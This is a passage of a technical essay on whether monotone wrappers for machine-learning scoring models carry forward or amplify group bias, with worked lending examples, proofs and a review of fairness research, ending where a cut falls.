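# Whether a monotone wrapper carries forward or amplifies a model's bias, and whether such systems should replace human decision makers

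## What a monotone wrapper does, and the warning its authors gave

Lenders, insurers, employers and universities use machine-learning models to score people. A lender's model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and years in the current job, to produce a score that is used to decide, or help decide, whether the applicant gets the loan. Engineers fit the model to past cases, and a flexible model can pick up strange patterns in the process. For example, it may give someone who earns $50,000 a year a worse score than it would give the same person earning $40,000.

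The output of a monotone function never falls when a chosen input rises and all other inputs stay fixed. A monotone wrapper corrects a trained model's outputs so that they follow this rule, without changing the model itself. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020) described such a wrapper for neural networks in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*. They warned that the corrected model could "reinforce the same biases" as the original, and that users must know its limits, especially where it replaces people. Their warning leaves open whether wrapping passes on a model's bias or makes it worse, and whether such systems should replace human decision makers.

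### All else equal

Wang and Gupta (2020) define monotonicity in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*. A model f is monotone in an input z, such as income, if f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every z, every δ > 0 and every value of the other inputs x.

The condition uses the same x on both sides, so it compares an applicant with a hypothetical applicant who earns more and is identical in every other recorded respect. It does not rank two real applicants who differ in several ways at once, so a nurse on $45,000 with no debts may score above or below a builder on $60,000 with an unpaid card. It also does not guarantee that a pay rise will help. If the rise comes with a new job, the applicant's years in the current job drop to zero, and the score can fall without breaching the condition.

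People want monotonicity for several reasons, and the most relevant here is fairness to the individual. Wang and Gupta trained a small neural network on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from two inputs, college grades and the score on the law-school admission test. Among students with a test score of 15, the network rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. Among students with an average of 2.5, it rated a test score of 10 above one of 15. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, use "score resentment" for the grievance of an applicant who would have done better with a worse record, and "class resentment" for that of someone who would have done better as a member of another race or sex. To avoid both, a model must be monotone in the merits and take no protected attribute as an input, so monotonicity alone meets only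 part of their requirement. They treat balance between groups as a separate goal.

Another reason to make a model monotone is to add prior knowledge that the data don't reliably show. In a dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders, Wang and Gupta had only 122 training cases of people three or more months behind on a payment. Their unconstrained model followed the noise and predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months late than among people two or three months late. Any banker would know that the risk of default rises as a payment becomes more overdue. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) notes that a constraint built into a model also holds on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sivaraman and colleagues add that monotone models are easier to trust and understand, but they base this on earlier work and did not test it with users.

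Two papers differ on how far the law requires monotonicity. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, states that regulation requires it in credit scoring and insurance pricing. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, reads US supervisory guidance as calling for sound and explainable models, and treats strict monotonicity in every input as a normative choice.

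A monotonicity constraint can go against the data. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7. A grade average of exactly 2.7 might then predict success better than a slightly higher one, and a constrained model could not reflect this. Whoever imposes the constraint is deciding that an applicant should not be scored lower for having a better grade, even if the data from one university would support it.

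### The envelope

The wrapper of Sivaraman and colleagues works on one applicant at a time. For example, a trained network f might score an applicant x, with income as the constrained input. When the wrapper is used to raise scores, a counterexample is a hypothetical applicant x′ who earns less than x, matches x on every other input, and still gets a higher score from f. There may be many counterexamples, and the wrapper needs the one with the highest score.

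Sivaraman and colleagues find it with a solver, a program that determines whether any set of numbers can satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Their method covers ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore translates into two rules, and the whole network into a list of such rules. They add the conditions that define a counterexample and use the solver to find the solution with the largest score. The answer is exact because the solver accounts for every possible income in the permitted range, not just a sample.

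Suppose the network gives a certain applicant 0.60 at an income of $30,000, 0.72 at $40,000 and 0.65 at $50,000. The fall from 0.72 to 0.65 is a violation, and there are two ways to remove it. The upper envelope raises scores, so the three become 0.60, 0.72 and 0.72. The lower envelope lowers them, to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.65. In general the upper envelope is

f^u(x) = max f(x′),

where x′ ranges over every point that is no higher than x in the constrained inputs and equal to x in all the rest. The point x itself belongs to that range, so an applicant with no counterexample keeps the original score. The lower envelope is the mirror image, a minimum over points that are no lower than x.

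The proof that f^u is monotone is short. If an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, the range keeps every x′ it had before and gains some new ones. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller than a maximum over part of it, so the corrected score cannot fall. The proof does not depend on how f was produced or whether its scores are any good, so the guarantee holds for every network. Every score the wrapper returns is also one the original network already gives, either to this applicant or to an imaginary one who differs only in the constrained inputs.

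When two or more inputs are constrained, the search has to cover them jointly. The appendix to the preprint by Sivaraman and colleagues shows how searching along one input at a time can fail. For the point (3, 5), such a search finds a high score at (3, 3) and uses it. For (7, 5), it can reach (1, 5) and (7, 2) but not (3, 3), which differs in both inputs, so it may settle on a lower score. Raising the first input from 3 to 7 would then lower the result. A joint search from (7, 5) avoids this because it includes (3, 3).

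The wrapper does all this when someone asks for a prediction. It doesn't store a corrected model or require anyone to check first whether the network is monotone everywhere, which is much harder. Wurm classifies that check as co-NP-complete, a class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. On the car data described below, Sivaraman and colleagues took 48 minutes to find the worst violation anywhere in the input space for a single constrained input, while correcting one prediction added a few seconds.

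### Monotone training

The older and more common approach is monotone training, which builds the constraint into the model while it learns. Archer and Wang did this in 1993 by allowing only non-negative weights in a neural network, so that a higher income, for example, could never lower the score. Later designs take maxima and minima of monotone functions, or interpolate between the entries of a table whose values must rise in order. In credit scoring, the usual tool is a boosted tree ensemble, a sum of many small decision trees, with a monotone constraint on each chosen input. Tan describes it as an increasingly standard part of lenders' systems, alongside simpler scorecards. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) mentions a patented monotone network for payment histories that is already in use. Other recent research includes *SMiLE* (2025), which trains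 networks under provable constraints, including monotonicity.

A softer variant adds a penalty for violations during training, which makes them rarer but doesn't guarantee that there are none. Tan says corrections made after training also lack a guarantee. This is true of many of them, but not of the envelope, which comes with a proof.

Sivaraman and colleagues also offer a soft method to accompany the wrapper. During training, they search the whole permitted range of the constrained inputs for the worst counterexamples to each training case, then label these and add them to the training data. This cut violations on test data by 62 percent on average. For yes-or-no predictions, each counterexample takes the label of the real case it came from. A lender whose past refusals were unjust would therefore copy those refusals onto invented applicants, though the paper did not test whether this does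 measurable harm.

Training a model under a constraint can change everything the model learns, including how much weight it puts on unconstrained inputs, while a wrapper can only raise or lower scores along the constrained inputs. Findings about one method are therefore at best weak evidence about the other.

### What the tests measured

Sivaraman and colleagues tested the wrapper on four public datasets. Auto MPG covers the fuel economy of cars, which should fall as weight, engine displacement and horsepower increase. Boston Housing covers house prices, which should rise with the number of rooms and fall as the crime rate increases. In Heart Disease, a patient's predicted risk should rise with resting blood pressure and cholesterol. In Adult, an extract from the US census, a person's predicted income class should rise with capital gains and weekly hours of work. For each dataset, they trained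 the best ordinary network they could find, counted how many cases had a counterexample on either side, and compared the network's error with that of the wrapped version.

| Dataset and measure | Constrained inputs | Test cases with a violation | Original network | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG, squared error | weight | 6.4% | 9.33 | 9.19 |
| Auto MPG, squared error | weight, displacement, horsepower | 54.7% | 9.33 | 9.63 |
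| Boston Housing, squared error | rooms | 7.9% | 14.37 | 14.19 |
| Boston Housing, squared error | crime rate | 16.5% | 14.37 | 14.02 |
| Heart Disease, accuracy | blood pressure | 74.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Heart Disease, accuracy | blood pressure, cholesterol | 98.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Adult, accuracy | capital gains | 1.4% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Adult, accuracy | weekly hours | 19.6% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A violation rate of 98.9 percent means that for nearly every patient, the network wrongly ordered that patient and some imaginary one who differed only in blood pressure and cholesterol. It does not mean that nearly every patient fared worse than a healthier real one. The two Adult figures are uncertain. The table of rates in the preprint's appendix gives weekly hours the higher rate, but a table of counts in the same appendix gives capital gains far more violations, so two rows were probably swapped.

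Wrapping reduced predictive quality little, if at all. The small changes in squared error were well within the variation between random splits of the data, and accuracy on Heart Disease and Adult was unchanged to two decimal places.

Accuracy, however, has little to do with bias. Sivaraman and colleagues measured no disparity between groups, before or after wrapping, on any dataset, although one of them, Adult, records sex and race and is widely used in fairness research. Equal accuracy before and after wrapping does not show that any disparity stayed the same. A wrapper that makes fifty right predictions wrong and fifty wrong ones right leaves accuracy unchanged, but the people affected by the two sets of changes may be very different. Accuracy also measures agreement with the recorded outcomes, so if those outcomes are biased, reproducing the bias raises a model's accuracy. Wang and Gupta's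 four law-school models had test accuracies within two tenths of a percentage point of one another, even though three of them penalised some students for better results.

For each dataset, Sivaraman and colleagues used whichever envelope, upper or lower, fitted the training data better. In lending, that choice determines whether every correction favours the applicant or goes against them, and fit to the training data seems a weak basis for making it.

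A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), warned that a single high rating for someone with no income could force a high rating on everyone. This overstates the problem, because the upper envelope copies a score only to people who match on all the unconstrained inputs. Sivaraman and colleagues replied that the envelope follows the learned function, not the raw data, so one odd record has little effect. They tested this by adding violations equal to 1 percent of the data, and their combined method of retraining plus envelope did as well as the ordinary network or better. The reviewer accepted the answer. But the test did not separate the envelope's effect from that of retraining, and if the network has learned a spuriously high score at some low income, the upper envelope will pass it on to every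 matching applicant who earns more.

The more lasting objection was to the small scale of the experiments and the method's difficulty with larger networks. The main criticisms in the NeurIPS meta-review were the small datasets and the computation needed to run a solver for each prediction. The networks used for the results in the table had three layers of 12 or 16 units, and the time per prediction grew markedly with network size.

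### The impact statement

NeurIPS asked authors that year to discuss the broader impact of their work, and Sivaraman and colleagues gave their warning in the paragraph they wrote in reply. They expect that where monotonicity is "a natural and fair requirement", removing violations "can increase the fairness of the predictions" and spare people some of the frustration of arbitrary outcomes. They also warn that someone may impose monotonicity on inputs that should not have it, and they concede that their method would make this possible. An insurer could, for example, force its prices to rise with a trait that has no proper bearing on risk, and the solver would enforce the rule without exception.

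The wrapped model, they write, is "still based on a model produced by a machine learning algorithm", so it could suffer from "the same disadvantages as the original model" and reinforce its biases. For this reason, they say, the user must know the system's limitations, "especially when using these models to replace people in decision making".

Sivaraman and colleagues write only that the wrapper "could" reinforce bias, and no experiment in their paper bears on whether it does. "Reinforce" might mean that the wrapper leaves a bias in place or that it makes the bias larger, which are different predictions. It is also unclear whether the "user" is the bank that buys the system or the loan officer who reads the score, and the paper gives no method for finding the limitations in a given case. The warning is mainly a call for awareness, and they do not write that such models must never replace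 people. They come closest in a remark in the published version, where they justify the solver's computing time by noting that if violations cause safety, ethical or legal problems, the real question is "whether it is safe to use machine learning at all".

The warning is in some tension with the paper's opening pages, which recommend monotonicity partly because it helps users trust a model. If a guarantee about income makes a loan officer trust the score in general, the officer may be less likely to look for faults the guarantee does not cover.

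### How a model becomes biased, and what it means for bias to grow

A wrapped model could inherit disadvantages from several sources. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, tell a story of two colleagues. One has a smile detector that fails more often on women, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rates women lower. Collecting more data doesn't help him, because his labels are past human judgements and the new ones carry the same bias.

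A related fault is choosing the wrong thing to predict. Police data record arrests, not crimes, so a model trained on them learns where officers made arrests. The best-known medical case is a US health-care algorithm, examined by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that used the cost of past care as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, cost understated how ill they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that ordinary validation cannot detect this fault, because it checks how well the model predicts the stand-in.

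Deleting race or sex from the inputs does not solve the problem, because other inputs are correlated with these attributes and serve as proxies for them. Cole and Williamson give attendance at a historically Black university as an example. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool used other proxies after gendered terms were removed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists the opposite problem, an important variable missing from the data, as one of the basic kinds of bias.

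Lack of data can also make a model less reliable for a small group. Suresh and Guttag note that this will usually happen to a group that makes up 5 percent of a population, even if the sample is perfect. A monotone constraint can help most here, because networks tend to learn false penalties for good grades or prompt payment where data is sparse. It can occasionally help with biased labels as well. In a made-up example by Wang and Gupta, the people who scored past résumés had marked down older candidates. An ordinary model learned to penalise long experience, but a model with a monotone constraint on experience could not. The constraint worked because it applied to the input that carried the bias. If the bias comes through postcode instead, a constraint on income does not directly affect it. If a model's scores already rise with income everywhere, a wrapper that enforces that constraint leaves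 the scores, and any disparity in them, unchanged.

That last case is bias carried forward, meaning a disparity in the original model that remains after someone imposes the constraint. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term "inherited bias" for bias that enters a system through inputs computed by an earlier system. A wrapper fits that description well, because it takes another model's scores as input. Amplified bias is a disparity that is larger after a step than before it. Cole and Williamson make a similar distinction between models that replicate the bias in their data and feedback loops that magnify it, as when a forecast leads to more police in a district, they make more arrests there, and those arrests raise the next forecast. Training, wrapping and use are separate steps, and a disparity can grow at one and shrink at another.

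Whether a disparity has grown also depends on the measure. Statistical parity means equal average scores, or equal rates of favourable decisions, across groups. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the protected group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the reference group's, so 1 means equal rates. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women. The gap in approval rates is 15 percentage points and the AIR is 0.75. If an upper envelope then raises enough scores to bring the rates to 80 and 64 percent, the gap widens to 16 points but the AIR improves to 0.80. One cannot tell from either number why the rates differ, and Suresh and Guttag caution that equal rates may be a sensible aim in hiring but a poor one in medicine, where sex or race can matter when interpreting a patient's symptoms.

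## What can be proved about wrapping a biased model

A wrapper does not change a model that is already monotone, however biased it is, and a model can be monotone in income while discriminating to any degree through another input. If a lender's model gives everyone in one postcode a score of zero, whatever they earn, its scores there are monotone in income and the wrapper returns zero for all of them. If the maker of a monotone model instead halves every score in that postcode, the scores are still monotone in income and the wrapper leaves them halved.

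If the model does violate the constraint, some scores change, and the effect on two groups follows from simple subtraction. Write f for the original score, g for the wrapped score and c = g − f for the correction. A group's average after wrapping is its average before plus its average correction, so for groups P and Q

gap after = gap before + (average correction in P − average correction in Q).

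The upper envelope, which only raises scores, widens a gap in P's favour exactly when P's members gain more on average than Q's. The lower envelope, which only lowers scores, widens the same gap when Q's members lose more on average than P's. Both conditions depend on where the model violates monotonicity and by how much, not on how biased it was to begin with.

The identity also limits how much a gap can change. Both groups' corrections have the same sign, so the change cannot exceed the larger of the two average corrections. The lower of the two violation rates that Sivaraman and colleagues reported for Adult, their census dataset, was 1.4 percent. At that rate, corrections to scores between 0 and 1 can move the average for the whole test set by at most 0.014. But if all the corrections fall in a group that makes up a tenth of the test set, that group's average could move by as much as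 0.14. On Heart Disease, 98.9 percent of cases had a violation, so the rate sets almost no limit.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A lender's model uses two inputs, postcode and years in work. The constraint is that the score never falls as years in work rise. Years in work take the values 1 to 4, equally common in both groups. In order of years in work, Group P, which lives in one postcode, scores 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and Group Q, which lives in another, scores 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0.55.

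Q's scores already rise at every step, so neither envelope changes them. P's scores dip from 0.6 to 0.5 between the second and third year. One envelope removes the dip by raising the third-year score, and the other by lowering the second-year score.

| Model | P's scores at 1, 2, 3 and 4 years | Mean gap, P minus Q | P approved | Q approved | Approval ratio, Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.075 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
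| Upper envelope | 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.10 | 75% | 25% | 0.33 |
| Lower envelope | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.05 | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |

So a wrapper can amplify bias. The upper envelope increases the disparity by both measures, even though it has the properties proved for it. It also creates a new difference among applicants with three years in work. Before wrapping, they score 0.5 in both postcodes and the lender refuses them all. After wrapping, those in P score 0.6 and get the loan, while those in Q still score 0.5 and are refused, although postcode is the only recorded difference between them.

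The lower envelope removes the disparity in approvals by denying loans to P's applicants with two years in work. Q's approval rate stays at 25 percent, and nobody in Q gains. The result can differ if the lender has a fixed number of loans to give. Suppose there are three loans for eight applicants, one of each kind, and a draw decides ties for the last places. The original scores give loans to two people in P and one in Q, a Q-to-P ratio of 0.50. The upper envelope lowers the ratio to 0.29. The lower envelope raises it to 0.80, and Q gains because its applicant with three years in work now has a one-in-three chance of the last loan.

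The effect on approvals also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.45 instead of 0.55, the lender would approve the same applicants under all three versions of the model: 75 percent of P and 50 percent of Q. The mean gap would still rise to 0.10 or fall to 0.05.

If the dip had been in Q's scores, the upper envelope would have narrowed the gap and the lower envelope would have widened it. False dips tend to appear where data is sparse, as it often is for small groups, so one might expect upper envelopes to help minorities and lower envelopes to hurt them. That is a guess about typical data and does not follow from the identity alone.

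The choice of envelope therefore matters a great deal for fairness. Sivaraman and colleagues pick the envelope that better fits the training data. In the example, that choice would depend only on the records of people in P, because the two envelopes agree about everyone in Q. The upper envelope would fit perfectly if 60 percent of P's applicants had repaid at both two and three years, and the lower would if 50 percent had. Q's position relative to P would then depend on how well people in P had repaid.

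### One bad score at the bottom

The upper envelope is a running maximum, so a single error can spread to other inputs. A NeurIPS reviewer objected to this and added that a yes-or-no classifier might give everyone the same answer.

In the example, suppose the network wrongly gives 0.9 to people in P with one year in work. P's scores are then 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and the mean gap is 0.225. The upper envelope gives 0.9 to everyone in P, so everyone in P is approved and the gap doubles to 0.45. The error does not spread between postcodes, so Q's scores stay the same. If the postcodes also divide two groups, one group gets the whole benefit of the mistake.

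The reviewer accepted the reply from Sivaraman and colleagues, but their supporting test is less direct than it looks. They altered copies of existing records by increasing an input that should raise the prediction and reducing the label. This produces falsely low outcomes at high inputs. The reviewer's case was a falsely high outcome at a low input, which is the kind that an upper envelope spreads.

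Other corrections are less sensitive to one extreme score. *Correcting an estimator of a multivariate monotone function with isotonic regression* (Westling, van der Laan and Carone, 2018) studies projection, which replaces a set of estimates with the monotone set closest to it in squared distance. With one constrained input, this means averaging any run of values that is out of order. P's original scores of 0.6 and 0.5 would both become 0.55.

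Averaging leaves the mean score in each postcode unchanged if equal numbers of people have each value, or if the calculation weights each value by the number of people who have it. In the example, the mean gap stays at 0.075. With the false score of 0.9, projection leaves the gap at 0.225, whereas the upper envelope doubled it. The gap is guaranteed to stay the same only when the unconstrained inputs separate the groups, as they do here. If people from both groups live in one postcode and differ in their years in work, averaging can still move score from one group to the other.

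A stable mean gap doesn't guarantee stable decisions, either. After projection, P's applicants with two and three years in work both score exactly 0.55 and get the loan, so the approval ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If the cut-off were 0.56, both would be refused and the ratio would be 1.00.

Westling and colleagues also mention a method by Daouia and Park that mixes the upper and lower envelopes. An equal mix gives the same result as projection in this example. Projection needs the scores over a whole grid of points, and Westling and colleagues knew of no algorithm designed specifically for three or more constrained inputs. An envelope needs only the highest or lowest score in its range.

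Their main theorem on accuracy is that projection never increases the largest error on the grid if the true relation is monotone. The same is true of the envelopes. For the upper envelope, suppose every original score is within e of the truth. The envelope gives an applicant either the original score or one from a hypothetical applicant with a lower input. That second score is at most e above the truth for the lower input, and the truth for the real applicant is at least as high. So the new score is at most e too high, and it cannot be more than e too low because the envelope never lowers a score.

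If every original score is within 0.05 of the true repayment rate, the wrapped scores are too, and the gap between two groups' average scores is within 0.10 of the true gap. But the average error can still grow when the largest error does not. Suppose P's true rates are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, and the original model's score is 0.1 too high at two years and right everywhere else. The upper envelope is 0.1 too high at both two and three years, so the largest error is unchanged but the average error doubles, in P's favour. Also, in the theorem, the truth means the quantity in the training records. If a lender's records understate how reliable one group is, the corrected scores stay close to the understated values.

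### Constraining the protected attribute itself

Wang and Gupta prove stronger results about groups, but for a different kind of constraint. They consider a model that takes the protected attribute as an input and must be monotone in it. In their main example, which concerns poverty, a college might require that a student from a poorer school never get a lower admissions score than a student from a richer school with the same record. The corresponding group-level aim is one-sided statistical parity, where poorer students' average score is at least as high as richer students'.

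Satisfying the individual rule does not guarantee the group aim. Suppose the only other input is whether a student took a preparatory course, which 80 percent of richer students did and 20 percent of poorer students did. The model gives richer students 0.80 with the course and 0.40 without it, and gives poorer students higher scores in both cases, 0.85 and 0.45. Yet richer students average 0.72 and poorer students 0.53, because most richer students took the course and most poorer students did not. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every category reverses when the categories are combined.

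Wang and Gupta's Lemma 1 limits how bad the reversal can get. Let j be the richer group and k the poorer one, and let C be the largest value, over all records x, of the share of group j with record x divided by the share of group k with that record. If scores are never negative and the model is monotone in poverty, then

average score in j ≤ C × average score in k.

The proof changes the richer group's average score in two steps. The first step gives each richer student the score that a poorer student with the same record would get. By monotonicity, this cannot lower the average. The second step replaces the richer group's mix of records with the poorer group's. No record is more than C times as common among the richer students as among the poorer students, so the new average is at least 1/C of the average before this step.

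In the example, C is 0.80/0.20 = 4. If the scores are probabilities of admission, the adverse impact ratio cannot fall below one quarter. The actual ratio is 0.53/0.72, or 0.74, well above this bound. A college that admits everyone who took the course and nobody else would reach the bound, since it admits 20 percent of poorer students and 80 percent of richer students, a ratio of exactly one quarter. This rule is still monotone in poverty. If both groups have the same mix of records, C is 1 and one-sided parity holds in full.

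The bound can weaken as a model takes more inputs. The ratio for a single input is an average of the ratios for the finer combinations that other inputs create, so each added input either raises the largest ratio or leaves it unchanged. If some record occurs among richer students but never among poorer ones, no finite C exists.

For yes-or-no decisions, Wang and Gupta give a tighter bound. It applies Bayes' theorem at one record x and uses how common that record is among the accepted people in each group. Any record gives a valid bound, so one can choose the record that gives the tightest. In the course example, the bound limits the richer students' admission rate to 1.44 times the poorer students' rate, and the actual ratio is 1.36. The improvement has little practical value, because anyone who knows the make-up of the accepted students in each group could normally compute the admission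 rates directly. A similar bound covers equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who would go on to succeed.

Parity does not imply monotonicity. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that picks every man above a certain height and every woman below it. If men and women have the same distribution of heights and the cut-off is the median, the team picks half of each. The team then has perfect parity, even though it treats men and women of the same height in opposite ways.

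Their Lemma 2 is closer to the question about wrappers, because it compares a model before and after correction. The correction is projection, applied across the levels of the protected attribute. With m levels, ordered from richest to poorest, Wang and Gupta define the average violation as the sum of the gaps between neighbouring levels, divided by m. Each middle level enters this sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except the two ends:

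average violation = (average score at the richest level − average score at the poorest level) / m.

Projection never raises a score at the richest level or lowers one at the poorest, so the gap between the two levels cannot grow in the richer group's favour. If projection raised a score at the richest level, restoring the original score would preserve the order and bring the result closer to the original model. That is impossible because projection is defined as the closest monotone fit. The same reasoning rules out lowering a score at the poorest level. The envelopes cannot widen the gap in the richer group's favour either, although Wang and Gupta do not discuss them. The upper envelope leaves the richest level unchanged and can only raise the poorest, while the lower envelope leaves the poorest unchanged and can only lower the richest.

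With two groups, the guarantee is complete because the two ends are the only groups. With more, the gap between another pair can widen. In an example with four poverty levels in Wang and Gupta's appendix, projection raises the violation between levels 1 and 2 from 0.85 to 1.2. One category contains 90 percent of the students at level 1 and 10 percent of those at level 2, and the other category adds nothing to the sum. Before projection, the scores in the first category are 1.0 at level 1 and 0.5 at level 2, so the violation is 1.0 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85. Afterwards both scores are 1.5, so it is 1.5 × 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.2. The appendix misprints the 0.1 in both calculations as 0.9, which would give 0.45 and 0, but its totals are correct.

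Averaging can raise both scores when a high score at level 0 is included in the average. For example, scores of 3, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 at the four levels would fit the published figures, since the first three average 1.5. Level 1 gains most from the higher score because most of its students are in the category that receives it. For the same four scores, the upper envelope would do worse than averaging, raising them all to 3 and the violation between levels 1 and 2 to 2.4. The lower envelope would cut the violation to 0.4.

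None of this protects group Q in the lending example, where the constraint was on years in work and the groups differed by postcode. Applied to years in work, Lemma 2 would concern the gap between people with short and long work histories, and the gap between P and Q could still grow, as it did. To get Wang and Gupta's guarantee for P and Q, the lender would have to use group membership as an input and require that Q never scores below P, all else equal. Cole and Williamson rule this out because they want no applicant to be able to say that they would have scored better as a member of another group.

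### Training for both aims at once

Cole and Williamson take another approach to group balance. They leave out the protected attribute and train the model for balance and monotonicity together. They illustrate this with simulated applicants who each have a single qualification score, X. Scores are centred on zero in both groups but vary more in the majority, which makes up 60 percent of applicants. Later performance equals X plus a little noise, so the true relation is monotone. The model must accept a fixed expected number of applicants and pick those who will perform best.

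Without a fairness penalty, the model accepts everyone with X above about 1. The majority has more people at the top, and its odds of acceptance are 2.58 times the minority's. Adding a penalty for unequal acceptance reduces the odds ratio to 1.13, but it does so by lowering good applicants' chances. Everyone with X between 0.9 and 4.0 has a lower chance of acceptance than someone at 0.9, because people in that range belong disproportionately to the majority. When Cole and Williamson also add the monotone constraint, the odds ratio is 1.11 and a higher X never lowers an applicant's chance.

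The constrained model achieves this by lowering the acceptance threshold and making acceptance less certain for the highest scorers. Half of each group scores above zero, so a rule that accepted everyone above zero with the same probability would be monotone and produce exact parity. However, the accepted applicants are weaker overall because the model rejects some of the best applicants at random.

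This solution depends on the shape of the two distributions. If the majority's scores were instead the minority's shifted upwards, a larger share of the majority would clear any cut-off. Every monotone rule based on X is a mixture of cut-offs, so the only one with equal acceptance rates would be one that ignores X. When one group is ahead across the whole distribution of X, a monotone constraint can therefore prevent a model that uses X from eliminating the disparity. A model without the constraint could reduce the disparity only by penalising people for better scores.

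A monotone model with several inputs has more room to change how groups compare, because different groups may be ahead on different inputs. Cole and Williamson trained networks on data from 9,800 male and 7,600 female law students to predict above-median first-year grades. The women tended to have better college grades and the men better admission-test scores. With a strong fairness penalty and no monotone constraint, the network favoured students with high college grades and low test scores, so many applicants would have been rated higher if they had reported a lower test score. The monotone constraint prevents this by design.

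Cole and Williamson ran the same comparison on 6,150 defendants scored for their risk of reoffending and on 1,000 German credit applicants. For each dataset, they trained 100 versions of each model with different weights on fairness and accuracy. At a given level of disparity between groups, the monotone networks were usually as accurate as the others or slightly less accurate. These experiments support monotone training with a fairness penalty. Cole and Williamson did not test a wrapper and leave corrections after training to future work.

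Wrapping the penalised model afterwards would probably undo some of its adjustment. In the simulation, the model's odds ratio is low because of the dip between 0.9 and 4.0, which a wrapper would remove. The upper envelope would raise everyone in that range to at least the score at 0.9. Under the stated distributions, that range contains about 29 percent of the majority and 18 percent of the minority. Unless the minority's corrections were much larger, the majority would gain more on average, and by the correction identity the gap would reopen. The lower envelope would mostly cut scores just below 0.9, where the minority is more concentrated. The joint method avoids this problem because it searches among monotone models for one with a small gap, so it does not rely on a dip.

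Fairness adjustments often disturb the order of people within a group, so this is unlikely to be peculiar to one simulation. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) describes a study in which Goethals and colleagues ranked people with an ordinary model, applied several fairness methods to the same data, and counted changes in rank within each group. Several methods often reordered people for no evident reason. A change of rank does not always breach monotonicity, since two people may differ in many ways, but it suggests that the adjusted model may contain dips that a wrapper would remove. Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-group fairness*, propose a remedy similar in spirit to Cole and Williamson's. They train for fairness within and between groups at the same time, and report better treatment within groups without reducing accuracy or fairness between groups.

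A lender that already has a wrapper could instead wrap first and adjust afterwards. Changing the cut-off for everyone keeps decisions monotone, because an applicant who clears the new cut-off still clears it if their score does not fall. Separate cut-offs for each group also keep decisions monotone within each group. In the lending example, cut-offs of 0.55 for P and 0.40 for Q, applied after the upper envelope, would approve 75 percent of each group. But two applicants with the same score could then get different decisions because of their group, which is the complaint Cole and Williamson set out to prevent.

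### Whether a higher score means a better prospect

Monotonicity in an input concerns how scores respond to facts about an applicant. It does not establish whether people with higher scores are better prospects. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) defines within-group monotonicity to mean that, within each demographic group, people with a higher score are at least as likely to be qualified as people with a lower one.

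Calibration does not ensure this. A calibrated model is one whose scores match actual rates, so that 60 percent of the people who score 0.6 are qualified. Suppose a model gives only two scores, 0.4 and 0.6:

| Score | Share from group A | Qualified in A | Share from group B | Qualified in B | Qualified overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

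These invented scores are perfectly calibrated overall, but they rank people backwards within each group. An employer who shortlists everyone with 0.6 would pass over the better candidates in both A and B. This is Simpson's paradox again, with scores in place of courses.

Okati and colleagues repair such a model by merging adjacent scores until no reversal remains. Finding the best merger is computationally intractable in general, but they give an efficient algorithm for the case where only adjacent scores may merge. This restriction also prevents merging from reversing the original model's ranking. In the table, the two scores would become one, and the employer could no longer tell the candidates apart. In simulated screening with US census data, the effect was usually smaller, with somewhat coarser scores and slightly longer shortlists.

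An envelope does not make this repair, because it corrects scores without using repayment records. It can make scores rise with income everywhere even though, within a group, applicants with higher scores still repay less often. It can also worsen a model's calibration. If half of P's applicants with three years in work do repay, the original score of 0.5 was right, and the upper envelope's 0.6 overstates their chance of repaying by a fifth.

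## Comparisons of constrained and unconstrained models on data

Wrapping a model can widen or narrow a gap between groups, depending on where the model's scores dip, and only data can show where real models dip. Several researchers have compared models fitted to the same data with and without monotone constraints. They built the constraints into training rather than wrapping a finished model, so their results are only indirect evidence about wrappers.

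### The cost in accuracy

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used five public datasets on loan defaults and bankruptcies and three popular programs for building boosted trees. For each combination, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without, on the same cases and inputs and with the same range of settings. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The price of monotonicity is the share of AUC lost:

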